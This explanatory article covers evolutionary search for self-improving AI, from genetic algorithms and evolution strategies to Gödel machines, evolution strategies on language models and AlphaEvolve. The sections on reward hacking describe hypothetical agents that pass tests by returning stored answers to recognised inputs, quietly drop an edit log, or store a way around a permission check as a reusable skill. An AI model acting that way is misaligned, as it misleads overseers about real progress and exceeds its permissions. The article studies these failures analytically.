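# Evolutionary search in self-improving AI systems and the risk of unintended optimisation

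## What evolutionary search is and how an AI system uses it to improve itself

Evolutionary search is a method for solving problems by repeated variation and selection. A computer makes variants of a candidate solution, scores each one, and makes the next variants from the ones it selects. Engineers began using the method in the 1960s to shape physical objects such as nozzles, and it later spread to timetabling, machine learning and many other fields. Some AI developers now apply it to AI systems, where the variants are sets of weights for a neural network, instructions for a language model, or versions of an agent's code. An AI system improves itself in this way when it helps to produce variants of itself and carries the successful ones forward. The risk comes from the score, because selection acts on whatever the score measures, which is seldom everything its designers want.

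### One generation by hand

Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing* describes the loop that different versions of evolutionary search share. The computer starts with a population of candidate solutions, usually random ones, and an evaluator scores each of them. The evaluator can be code, a test suite, a model or a person, and its score is the candidate's fitness. The computer then picks parents and produces offspring by making small random changes or by mixing two parents. The evaluator scores the offspring, some of them replace older members of the population, and the cycle repeats. Fitness can affect both which candidates become parents and which survive. Because offspring inherit most of their features from their parents, gains can accumulate over many rounds.

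A genetic algorithm is the version that varies encoded candidates by mutation and by recombining parents. The smallest useful illustration has strings of eight bits and a fitness equal to the number of 1s. Suppose the random starting population is this:

| Variant | String | Fitness | Chance of selection on each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11010100 | 4 | 4/12 |
| B | 00101111 | 5 | 5/12 |
| C | 01000010 | 2 | 2/12 |
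| D | 00010000 | 1 | 1/12 |

The last column follows the classic rule, roulette-wheel selection, in which a string's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. Suppose four draws produce A, B, B and C. The fittest string, B, appears twice, D does not appear, and C was chosen by luck.

The algorithm pairs A with B and B with C. Each pair has a certain probability of crossover, the exchange of material between two parents. In this example, crossover happens only to A and B. The algorithm cuts both strings after the third bit and swaps the tails, so that 110|10100 and 001|01111 become 11001111 and 00110100, with scores of 6 and 3. Mutation then gives every bit a small chance of flipping. Here only the fourth bit of the better child flips, producing 11011111, which scores 7.

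The new population is 11011111, 00110100, 00101111 and 01000010. Its average fitness is 4.25, up from 3, and its best string scores 7, up from 5. That string's lineage, the chain of ancestors and changes behind it, is A, B, one crossover and one mutation. Luck played a large part, and the same operations could just as well have broken up a good string. Over many generations, though, the strings that chance improves leave more offspring than those it damages.

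The procedure did not depend on what the bits stood for. Every step would be the same if each bit switched on one feature of a software agent and fitness were the number of tasks the agent completed.

Selection also makes the members of a population more alike. Eiben and Schoenauer warn of premature convergence, in which the population ends up in one small region of the possibilities and loses the advantage of having many candidates. Some systems guard against this by keeping an archive of earlier variants from which they can draw new parents.

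### Genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and metaheuristics

John Holland developed the genetic algorithm at the University of Michigan and published a theory of it in a 1975 book. *A History of Metaheuristics* (Sörensen, Sevaux and Glover, 2017) credits him as the first to recognise the importance of both a population and crossover. Holland's theory was that good parts of solutions become more common from one generation to the next, as the run of four 1s at the end of string B did above. Later critics found the theory of limited use, but the algorithm became very popular.

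Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed a different version as students at the Technical University of Berlin, where they wanted a procedure for running physical experiments. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes its two rules. The first was to change all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random. The second was to keep the result if it was no worse and otherwise go back. In a June 1964 test on a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow, the procedure beat two methods from numerical mathematics, one of which followed estimated gradients. A later experiment on a hot-water nozzle produced a shape so odd that the engineers took a while to understand the physics that made it work.

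This became the evolution strategy, which usually works on real numbers. It adds random noise to them and moves towards the variants that score best. A candidate with the values (0.50, 1.20) might become (0.53, 1.14), and the new pair replaces the old one if it scores at least as well. Early versions moved in discrete steps and could get stuck where every neighbouring position was worse, so the Berlin group switched to continuous variables and normally distributed noise, which makes small changes common and large ones rare but possible. Rechenberg analysed two simple test functions and found that the best step size is the one at which roughly one mutation in five succeeds.

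Later evolution strategies keep several parents and many offspring. Unlike the standard genetic algorithm, they pick parents at random and use fitness to decide which variants survive to be parents in the next round. Many also store the step size inside each variant, so that it mutates and passes to offspring along with the solution. Selection then tunes the search procedure as well as the solution, which makes this a small, early example of a search that improves its own way of searching. The boundary between evolution strategies and genetic algorithms has since blurred. Eiben and Schoenauer treat them as versions of one technology, and say the usefulness of crossover, which was once fiercely disputed, depends on the problem.

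Both are metaheuristics. A heuristic is a procedure that looks for a good solution with a reasonable amount of computation, without guaranteeing the best one. Fred Glover coined "metaheuristic" in 1986, and Sörensen and colleagues define it as a high-level, problem-independent framework for developing heuristics. The evolutionary loop fits this definition because the user supplies only a way to represent candidates, a way to vary them and a way to score them. However, such a general method can perform worse than specialised ones. Eiben and Schoenauer note that evolution alone cannot compete with specialised methods on many scheduling and routing problems, and that trying it on smooth numerical problems is a mistake. The case for using evolution is strongest where specialised methods do not apply.

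### Three questions about a self-improving system

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call a system self-improving when it helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". This definition covers cases ranging from a chatbot correcting a draft to an agent rewriting its own program. The cases differ in what may change, who proposes the change, and who decides whether to keep it. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, use nine dimensions, which also cover when updates happen and which tasks they should serve, but the three distinctions above matter most for safety.

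The answer to the first question is the system's editable scope, the parts that the search is able to change. It can include:

- the weights, which are the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour;
- training settings, such as the size of each learning step or the mixture of training data;
- prompts, the written instructions that a language model receives;
- programs that the system writes to solve a problem, such as a scheduling routine;
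- the harness, which is the code around a language model that makes it an agent: its prompts, tools, memory and workflow;
- the improvement procedure itself, meaning the code or instructions that produce and select new variants.

Classical algorithms use a random number generator to propose new variants. In many newer systems, a language model reads a variant, often together with a record of its failures, and writes a modified version. Zhou and colleagues classify updates by whether they come from the agent being improved, a separate "teacher", or both. The source of the updates affects how well the term "self-improvement" fits. It applies only loosely when an engineer's script adds noise to a network's weights and keeps the best result, because the network contributes nothing to the proposal. It fits better when a coding agent edits its own harness, because the ability being selected for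 also produces the next variant.

People can review each change before keeping it, keep changes according to an automatic score and audit the results, or leave the decision to an automatic process that no one reviews. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed take the second approach, using a fixed evaluator outside the system being improved. Systems that also rewrite their own evaluator are rare in these papers, though companies may use methods they have not published.

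Two further conditions limit the term. First, *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires an update to have a persistent effect on behaviour, so a correction that disappears with the conversation does not qualify. Second, lasting improvement is recursive only if gains make the system better at producing further gains. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reserves "recursive development" for systems that modify the procedures behind their future updates. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but it finds no evidence so far of unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

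### A score in place of a gradient or a proof

Developers normally train neural networks by gradient descent. They calculate how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then adjust all the weights to reduce it. This works only if the error changes smoothly with the weights, and the performance of a prompt or program doesn't change smoothly with its text. Deleting one character from a program may have no effect or may stop it running, and there is no derivative from which to predict the result. A test score such as "41 of 50 passed" doesn't show how to change the program either. Evolutionary search can still use that score because it only needs to compare variants.

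The same property is a weakness. Eiben and Schoenauer observe that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm has. If developers don't build a requirement into the score, the encoding or the way variants arise, nothing steers the search towards meeting it. Eiben and Schoenauer also estimate that scoring takes 99% of the computation in most real problems, which gives developers a reason to prefer quick, partial tests.

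A much stricter standard for self-modification exists on paper. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever they know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

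u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of the environment, r(t) the reward at the present time t, and T the end of the machine's life. E_μ is the average over the environment's possible reactions, weighted by their probabilities. The proof searcher goes through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it finds a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching further, so the proof also shows that rewriting now gives higher utility than waiting for a better rewrite. The rewrite may then replace any part of the machine's code, including the proof searcher.

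Requiring proof that a change is an improvement means that even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over some real improvements, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. A machine with limited time and memory must pass over many more. Schmidhuber's earlier learners relied on experience instead, making changes to themselves and periodically undoing those that had not been followed by faster reward. Present-day systems do something similar. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with scores on coding benchmarks, on the assumption that higher scores indicate greater ability.

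In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed update. The gate is sound if it never accepts an update that is not an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both if the candidates may be arbitrary programs. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. The Gödel machine is sound, relative to its axioms and its utility function, but not complete. An ordinary test suite guarantees neither soundness nor completeness.

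The theorem concerns the worst case, and an engineer is unlikely to meet that particular program by accident. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate with a fixed testing budget and a finite list of proposals is guaranteed to find an improvement whenever the list contains one. This weaker guarantee covers only the score that the bounded tests compute, so the system's true quality can fall while that score rises.

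### Fitness, intended goal and reward hacking

Fitness is the score the search selects on, and it only partly measures the intended goal, which is what the designers want. Reward hacking is gaining a high score without achieving the intended goal, and a variant that does this is an exploit. In Moser and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of soundness, because the gate accepts something that is not an improvement. Unintended optimisation is a broader term for selection for any behaviour that raises fitness but that the designers did not want or did not foresee. It includes harmless surprises such as the Berlin nozzle.

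In a hypothetical case, a team evolves an agent to repair faults in accounting software, and fitness is the number of tests, out of 200, that the repaired software passes within ten minutes. One variant repairs most of the faults and passes 180. Another repairs nothing but passes all 200 by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers. This variant is an exploit, and selection favours it. A third makes the same repairs as the first but no longer keeps a log of its edits, and the time it saves lets ten more tests finish. If repair was the whole goal, this is not reward hacking, but the search has still selected against a log that the team may have valued and never thought to score. None of these variants needs anything like an intention, since a random edit could have removed the log.

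A proof requirement would not have removed the problem, because proving that a change increases utility does not show that the utility function expresses what the designers wanted. A Gödel machine whose utility function was the number of passed tests could prove that the stored answers increase its utility, and adopt them. Schmidhuber gives a more extreme example, in which the environment gives the most reward for repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible, and the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

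Inheritance makes such failures last longer than they would in a system that does not change. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and retains nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, receives a high score for the task and applies it again in later work. A model trained on that work may learn the same workaround. Later variants can inherit only the stored workaround, even long after the task that produced it is over.

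## Evolving a model's weights and training settings

A neural network's weights are a long list of real numbers, so an evolution strategy can work on them directly. The Berlin group's first version kept any mutated copy that did no worse than its parent. The version researchers now apply to language models discards every copy and uses the copies' scores only to decide in which direction to move the parent's weights.

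### The evolution-strategy update

Call the parent's weights θ. One round of the search goes like this:

1. Draw N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, with one number for each weight. The numbers come from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Make N copies of the model and add σεᵢ to the weights of copy i, where σ sets the size of the noise.
3. Run each copy on the task and record its score, F(θ + σεᵢ).
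4. Multiply each list of noise by its copy's score, average the results, and move the parent in that direction.

In symbols, with α as the step size:

g = (1 / Nσ) × Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

new θ = θ + αg

A model with a single weight shows why this works. Let F(x) = −(x − 1)², which peaks at x = 1, and start the parent at x = 0. Draws of +1 and −1, scaled by σ = 0.5, put the two copies at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, where they score −0.25 and −2.25. Without differentiating F, we can estimate the slope as g = (−0.25 × 1 + −2.25 × −1) / (2 × 0.5) = 2. The true slope is −2(x − 1), which is also 2 at x = 0. With α = 0.1, the parent moves to x = 0.2 and its score rises from −1 to −0.64.

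The match is exact here because the curve is a parabola and the two draws mirror each other. In general, the method climbs a blurred version of F, written F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)], which is the average score of the noisy copies around θ. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) both give this objective. In the example, the blurred curve is the original lowered by 0.25, with its peak at the same θ. Where F is jagged, the two curves can have quite different peaks.

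The method can work even when every copy scores worse than its parent. With the parent at x = 0.9, the copies are at 1.4 and 0.4 and score −0.16 and −0.36, both worse than the parent's −0.01. The estimate is still 0.2, the true slope, and the parent still moves towards the peak. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found the same thing in a language model with 7 billion weights. From partway through training, all 30 noisy copies scored below the parent in round after round, and the parent kept improving. Their explanation is that almost any large random step does harm at that stage, but differences in the amount of harm show which directions are good. Averaging then preserves the useful part of the noise and cancels much of the rest. Moving the parent towards only the best of the 30 copies, by a step the size of a normal update, also improved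 it, but by less.

The search never has to score the parent, the model it is improving, so Dailey and colleagues had to add an evaluation of the parent to each round to see what was happening.

### How the search adapts its own settings

A value of σ that suits the start of a search is often too large near the end. Rechenberg's result that about one mutation in five should succeed became a rule for adjusting σ during the search. The program counts how many recent mutations improved on their parent. If more than a fifth did, the steps are probably too small and the program enlarges σ; if fewer did, it shrinks σ. A common version divides σ by 0.85 to enlarge it and multiplies σ by 0.85 to shrink it.

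Strategies that store the step size σ inside each variant don't need such a rule. The algorithm first multiplies a child's inherited σ by a random factor, then uses the result to mutate the child's solution. A child with an unsuitable σ therefore tends to end up with a poor solution and leave no offspring.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier set out in a 2001 paper, also learns the shape of the noise. It draws variants from a Gaussian distribution with centre m and covariance σ²C, where the matrix C records how changes in one variable go together with changes in another. After each round it moves m to a weighted average of the best variants and adjusts C towards the steps that produced them. If good variants keep raising two variables together, later noise tends to raise or lower both together. CMA-ES sets σ from the recent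 path of m, increasing it when successive steps go in the same direction and reducing it when they cancel out. For d weights, C has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ numbers for 7 billion weights. That is far too many to store, so work on whole language models generally uses a fixed σ and the same noise in every direction.

The one-fifth rule would give bad advice in that setting. In the runs that Dailey and colleagues describe, the success rate was close to zero, so the rule would have shrunk σ. They tried that. With σ at a quarter or a tenth of the usual 0.001, more copies beat the parent but training made much less progress. Scores jump up and down slightly with even tiny changes to the weights, and this jitter hides the differences between copies that lie close together. In their simplified model the best noise size is

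σ* = (2s² / tr[Q²])^(1/4)

where s is the size of the jitter and tr[Q²] measures how sharply the score curves around the parent. More jitter calls for larger noise, and sharper curvature calls for smaller noise.

Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, evolves training settings while networks train. A group of networks trains in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each learning step). The program periodically compares their scores, replaces the weights and settings of a low-scoring network with those of a high-scoring one, and slightly changes the copied settings. Suppose four networks with learning rates of 0.1, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.003 score 52, 61, 58 and 40. The fourth might then continue with the second's weights and a learning rate of 0.036. Over a whole run, the surviving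 lineage follows a schedule of settings that nobody specified in advance.

In population-based training, gradient descent reduces the training error, while selection acts on any score the developers can compute, such as games won. Selection favours short-term gains because it compares networks at each checkpoint. Lowering the learning rate often improves the score immediately, even when a higher rate would eventually produce a better one, so the population can settle too early. All these methods adjust numbers within a fixed procedure, whereas some agents can rewrite the procedure itself.

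### Evolution strategies on whole language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, first released in September 2025, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) applied the plain evolution strategies update to every weight of models with up to 14 billion weights, using 30 copies per round. Until recently, most researchers had assumed that random search over billions of weights was hopeless. Earlier evolution strategies had used 10,000 or more copies per round on networks with a few million weights at most, and attempts on language models had used CMA-ES to adjust only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers.

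The method replaces each copy's score in the formula with a z-score, which is the score's distance from the average of the 30 scores divided by their standard deviation, so only the copies' relative standing counts. It also saves memory by storing each copy's random seed and regenerating the noise when needed. The machines exchange only seeds and scores, and none calculates a gradient.

The main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine a few given numbers into an equation that equals a target. Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 problems for 500 rounds and tested on 2,000 others. They compared the evolution strategy with three reinforcement-learning methods, PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several answers to each question from a single model, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and uses gradients to make the wording of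 the better answers more likely. They kept the evolution strategy's settings the same throughout, but searched for good settings for the reinforcement-learning methods on each model separately. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with the best reinforcement-learning result for each model.

| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
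| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The apparent lead of evolution strategies over GRPO depends heavily on how well GRPO was set up. On the 1.5B Qwen model, one implementation of GRPO solved 14.8% of the problems and another 27.8%. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same evolution-strategy code against a third implementation. On Countdown, GRPO scored higher instead, with 56.4% against 53.0% on that model and 37.6% against 15.2% on the 1B Llama. Across four tasks and two models, GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by a few points.

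Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning produce similar results on mathematics. Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train a 7B Qwen model that scored 53.0% on the MATH500 benchmark before training. Three of the resulting checkpoints scored between 76.6% and 80.6%, compared with 78.0% to 80.6% for three published reinforcement-learning models. Training also raised a 14B model's score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, from 0.2% to 29.5%. By October 2026, *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had introduced a version that weights problems by difficulty and replays selected ones. Across five models, it averaged 73.53% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 72.07% for the plain evolution strategy and 73.26% for GRPO. These differences are small, and the method's practical advantage is that it needs less memory.

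Larger models don't seem to need larger populations. Ba and colleagues found that after 300 updates on GSM8K, populations of 16 copies did almost as well as populations of 64 for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, while a model with 0.5 billion weights needed 32.

### Reward hacking and noisy copies

Qiu and colleagues also report that their method is less prone to reward hacking. They trained the 7B Qwen model to give short answers, using a score that rewarded brevity and gave no direct credit for being right. They used two training prompts, one asking for 3 + 5 and the other asking whether penguins can fly if all birds can, and tested on eight held-out questions, such as the capital of France. They counted a model as hacking if its answers were short but contained nonsensical symbols instead of words.

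GRPO sometimes did this when it had little or no penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved. Some runs hacked at penalty weights of 0 and 0.01, but none did at 0.0167 or above. The evolution strategy had no penalty and never hacked, although its brevity scores were just as high. Its best setting averaged 0.919 with a KL divergence of 0.81, while GRPO's best setting without hacking averaged 0.911 with a divergence of 1.59.

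This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers one model, one easily gamed score and four runs per setting. A method that leads to hacking in one run out of five would show no hacking in four runs about 41% of the time. The averages for the two GRPO settings where hacking occurred also leave out the hacked models.

There is still a plausible mechanism. GRPO samples randomly at every word, which gives it many chances to find a single rewarded symbol. The evolution strategy instead randomises the weights once for each copy, which then answers deterministically. It also optimises the score averaged over nearby weights, so a solution has to keep working when its weights change slightly.

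A hypothetical model with one weight shows the effect of the blurring. An honest solution scores 0.8 over a wide range of values. One exploit scores 1.0, but only within 0.01 of an exact value, and 0 everywhere else nearby. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of that exploit lands inside the window about 1.6% of the time, so its blurred score is about 0.016 and the search does not select it. A second exploit scores 1.0 anywhere within 2 units of its centre. Nearly every noisy copy of it still works, so its blurred score is almost exactly 1.0 and the search selects it over the honest solution.

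Averaging over noise therefore selects against fragile exploits and in favour of sturdy ones, which still work when the weights change slightly. Many of the exploits that worry developers are probably sturdy. Returning stored answers to recognised tests, for example, is a general habit much like an ordinary skill, and there is no obvious reason why it should depend on exact weights. The noise is also small in practice. At σ = 0.001, it removes only exploits that fail under changes of about that size. Qiu and colleagues treat smoothing as a hypothesis about why the two methods behave so differently, and say it still lacks direct evidence.

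Some newer work comes close to defining success as giving the same answer despite noise. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes a system that keeps learning from questions without being given the answers. It makes noisy copies of the model, takes one answer from each, and rewards the answers that agree with the majority, even when most of the copies share a mistake. The noise provides variety, but the model learns through a different kind of update, which trains it on its rewarded answers.

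### Forgetting and weight drift

Fitness on Countdown measures only how well a model does at Countdown. In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues tested how training for it affects a model's other abilities. They trained the 1.5B Qwen model on Countdown and tested it along the way on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense sentence completion. With the evolution strategy, the model nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 rounds, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, to about 10% below its peak. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy held steady.

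After 500 rounds, the evolution strategy had also moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. It changed nearly all of the weights, while GRPO left around 95% of them almost untouched. Abdi and colleagues attributed the forgetting to this drift, based on one model, one training task and one test of earlier skills.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explained where the drift comes from. Most directions in a model's weight space have almost no effect on the task, so the scores give no guidance along them, and the leftover noise from each round pushes the model about at random. The result is a random walk, for which the expected squared distance after T rounds is

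E‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α²Td / N

Dailey and colleagues' main experiment had α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights. The formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. GRPO's distances at the same points were 1.00 and 1.84. Z-scores depend only on relative standing, so the steps don't get shorter when there is little left to learn. This fits the continued decline on HellaSwag after performance on Countdown had levelled off. For the 7-billion-weight model, they estimated that the useless movement in each update was about 15,000 times the useful movement.

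A language model that still improves when its weights move so much at random must be insensitive to most of that movement, so distance alone is a poor measure of damage. In the experiments by Hoy and colleagues, a model learned four tasks in sequence. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose by 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. Training for 300 rounds per task badly damaged the skills learned earlier, while 100 rounds did much less harm.

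One of the 2026 replies to Abdi and colleagues came from Cognizant, whose laboratory produced *Evolution Strategies at Scale* and which has a stake in the method. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) reports that HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 rounds of one run and then recovered by the end. The average loss across the tests of earlier skills was about 5 points with 30 copies and almost nothing with 256, which took correspondingly more computation. Anchored weight decay, a remedy that needs less computation, pulls the weights slightly back towards their original values after every update. It brought the average loss close to zero with 30 copies and added 1 to 2% to the running time. The weights still ended up much further from the start than under GRPO, which is further evidence that the distance itself doesn't cause the harm. GRPO also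 forgot badly in some of Cognizant's runs.

Ba and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier result came from overfitting to a small training set. In their experiments, the evolution strategy moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet the models largely kept their other skills. The researchers could also undo most of the smaller weight changes without losing much of what the model had gained. Abdi and colleagues had used 200 examples, as had Hoy and colleagues for each of their tasks, so overfitting could explain both sets of losses. It less easily explains Cognizant's comparison of population sizes, because extra copies shorten the random walk without adding training examples.

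The finding that skills survive also depends partly on the measure. Ba and colleagues emphasise whether at least one of 32 attempts is correct, a measure by which the evolution strategy does better than GRPO. With a single attempt, their 7B model's average score over six tasks fell from 60.1% to 59.6%, and the model got slightly worse even at the task it had trained on.

Drift under evolution strategies is therefore well established. Models also forget some abilities in some settings, but developers can limit this by using shorter runs or larger populations, or by pulling the weights back towards their original values. They will know to do so only if they test for abilities that the search doesn't score. The tests so far mostly cover reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction-following, and Cognizant leaves the effect on safety-relevant behaviour to its next phase of research.

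## Evolving programs and prompts with a language model as the source of variation

The random noise used in evolution strategies does not depend on the task, which is why so much of each update is wasted. A language model can instead base its changes on information it is given about the task, while scoring and selection work as before.

### What a model adds to mutation

A random change to the text of a program usually breaks it. A language model's edits mostly follow the rules of the programming language and build on the logic of the parent. They can also be large enough to replace a method together with everything that depends on it. A series of small random mutations would have to pass through half-changed versions that don't run, and selection would discard them. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions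 of samples from small models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

Calling a language model costs far more than flipping a bit, so the choice of model matters. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that was 15 to 30 times cheaper per token, the unit of text that providers charge for. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate solutions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one, perhaps because the weaker model's odd suggestions kept the population varied.

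The model also contributes what it learned in training, including how people usually write tests. Public code contains many test suites and scoring scripts, and a model trained on them can predict that a checker will try an empty list, use small inputs or allow a rounding error of one part in a million. This helps it write programs that handle edge cases, but it also makes some exploits easier to reach, because the model can write a shortcut in one edit that random mutation would have to produce by chance over several steps.

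### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a coding agent of the same name that improves algorithms by editing their code directly. Google now sells the agent as a cloud service, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes its evolutionary loop in detail.

The user supplies three things. One is a seed program, which must run but need not be good. Another is a pair of comment lines in that program marking the editable scope, the block that AlphaEvolve may change. The last is an evaluator, which runs on the user's own machines and returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve always tries to raise these numbers, so a user who wants a faster program submits its running time with a minus sign. The loop then runs as follows:

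1. AlphaEvolve chooses parents from its program database, the archive of all earlier variants. It usually favours high scores. If there are several scores, it can also draw from the Pareto frontier, the variants that no other variant matches on every score and beats on at least one.
2. It assembles a prompt from the problem description, any background documents, the parent's code and notes from earlier evaluations.
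3. A language model writes a new version of the marked block.
4. The user's evaluator runs the new program and returns its scores, with short notes such as "passed 5 out of 5 unit tests".
5. The database stores the code, scores and notes with a link to the parent, and the cycle repeats.

A run makes 100 programs by default and can make up to 100,000. To keep the population varied, the database can divide it into "islands" that evolve separately. It can also use MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of traits that define a kind. A long program can then survive as the best of the long ones even if a short program scores higher.

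### Two rounds of circle packing

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, explains the method with a simple problem: place N equal circles inside a square with sides of length 1 and make them as large as possible. The evolved program proposes only the centres c₁ to c_N, where cᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ). The evaluator works out the largest radius that fits:

r = min( minᵢ {xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ, yᵢ, 1 − yᵢ}, ½ minᵢ<ⱼ ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖ )

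The score is the smaller of two numbers: the shortest distance from any centre to a side of the square, and half the shortest distance between two centres.

Here is an invented run with five circles, scored by that formula.

| Round | Variant | Where the program puts the centres | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | A | In a row across the middle | 0.100 |
| 1 | B | On a grid of three columns and two rows, with one place empty | 0.167 |
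| 1 | C | One in the middle and four near the corners, each 0.25 from its two nearest sides | 0.177 |
| 2 | D | As C, but with the four outer centres 0.30 from the sides | 0.141 |
| 2 | E | As C, but with a loop that tries many distances and keeps the best | 0.207 |

In the first round, the model receives A and its score and generates two new layouts. Both score higher than the seed, and the database stores them. In the second round, AlphaEvolve selects C as the parent. According to the evaluator's note on C, the middle circle touches its neighbours while there is still room at the sides. Variant D changes one number in the wrong direction, as a random mutation might. Variant E responds to the note with a loop that tests distances from 0.15 to 0.25 in steps of 0.001. The loop arrives at 0.207, close to the best possible radius for five circles, which is about 0.2071.

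Variant E searches for an answer each time it runs, rather than containing a fixed one. Georgiev and colleagues used this approach for most of their 67 mathematical problems. They evolved programs that each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far. One slow call to a language model could start a search through millions of candidates using little compute. Early in an evolutionary run, selection tended to favour programs that explored widely, and later it favoured programs that made fine adjustments.

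### What AlphaEvolve did for Google's own systems

Google DeepMind reports in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, Google's AI chip, and sped up FlashAttention, a widely used routine inside language models, by up to 32.5%.

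AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, the family of Google language models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. This made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine had taken up about 4 or 5% of the training time.

This is self-improvement in a limited sense. Gemini proposed a change that made later versions of Gemini faster to train, but a 1% reduction in training time doesn't in itself make a model better at proposing changes. Ten successive reductions of that size would still leave about 90% of the original training time. People were also involved at each step, choosing the routine, writing the evaluator, and deciding whether to use the result and what to do with the time it saved. AlphaEvolve's own search procedure was outside the code it could edit.

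Use of the system has grown considerably since then. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) calls it a core component of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a task that had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, announced its general release on 9 July. One customer, the payments company Klarna, doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs.

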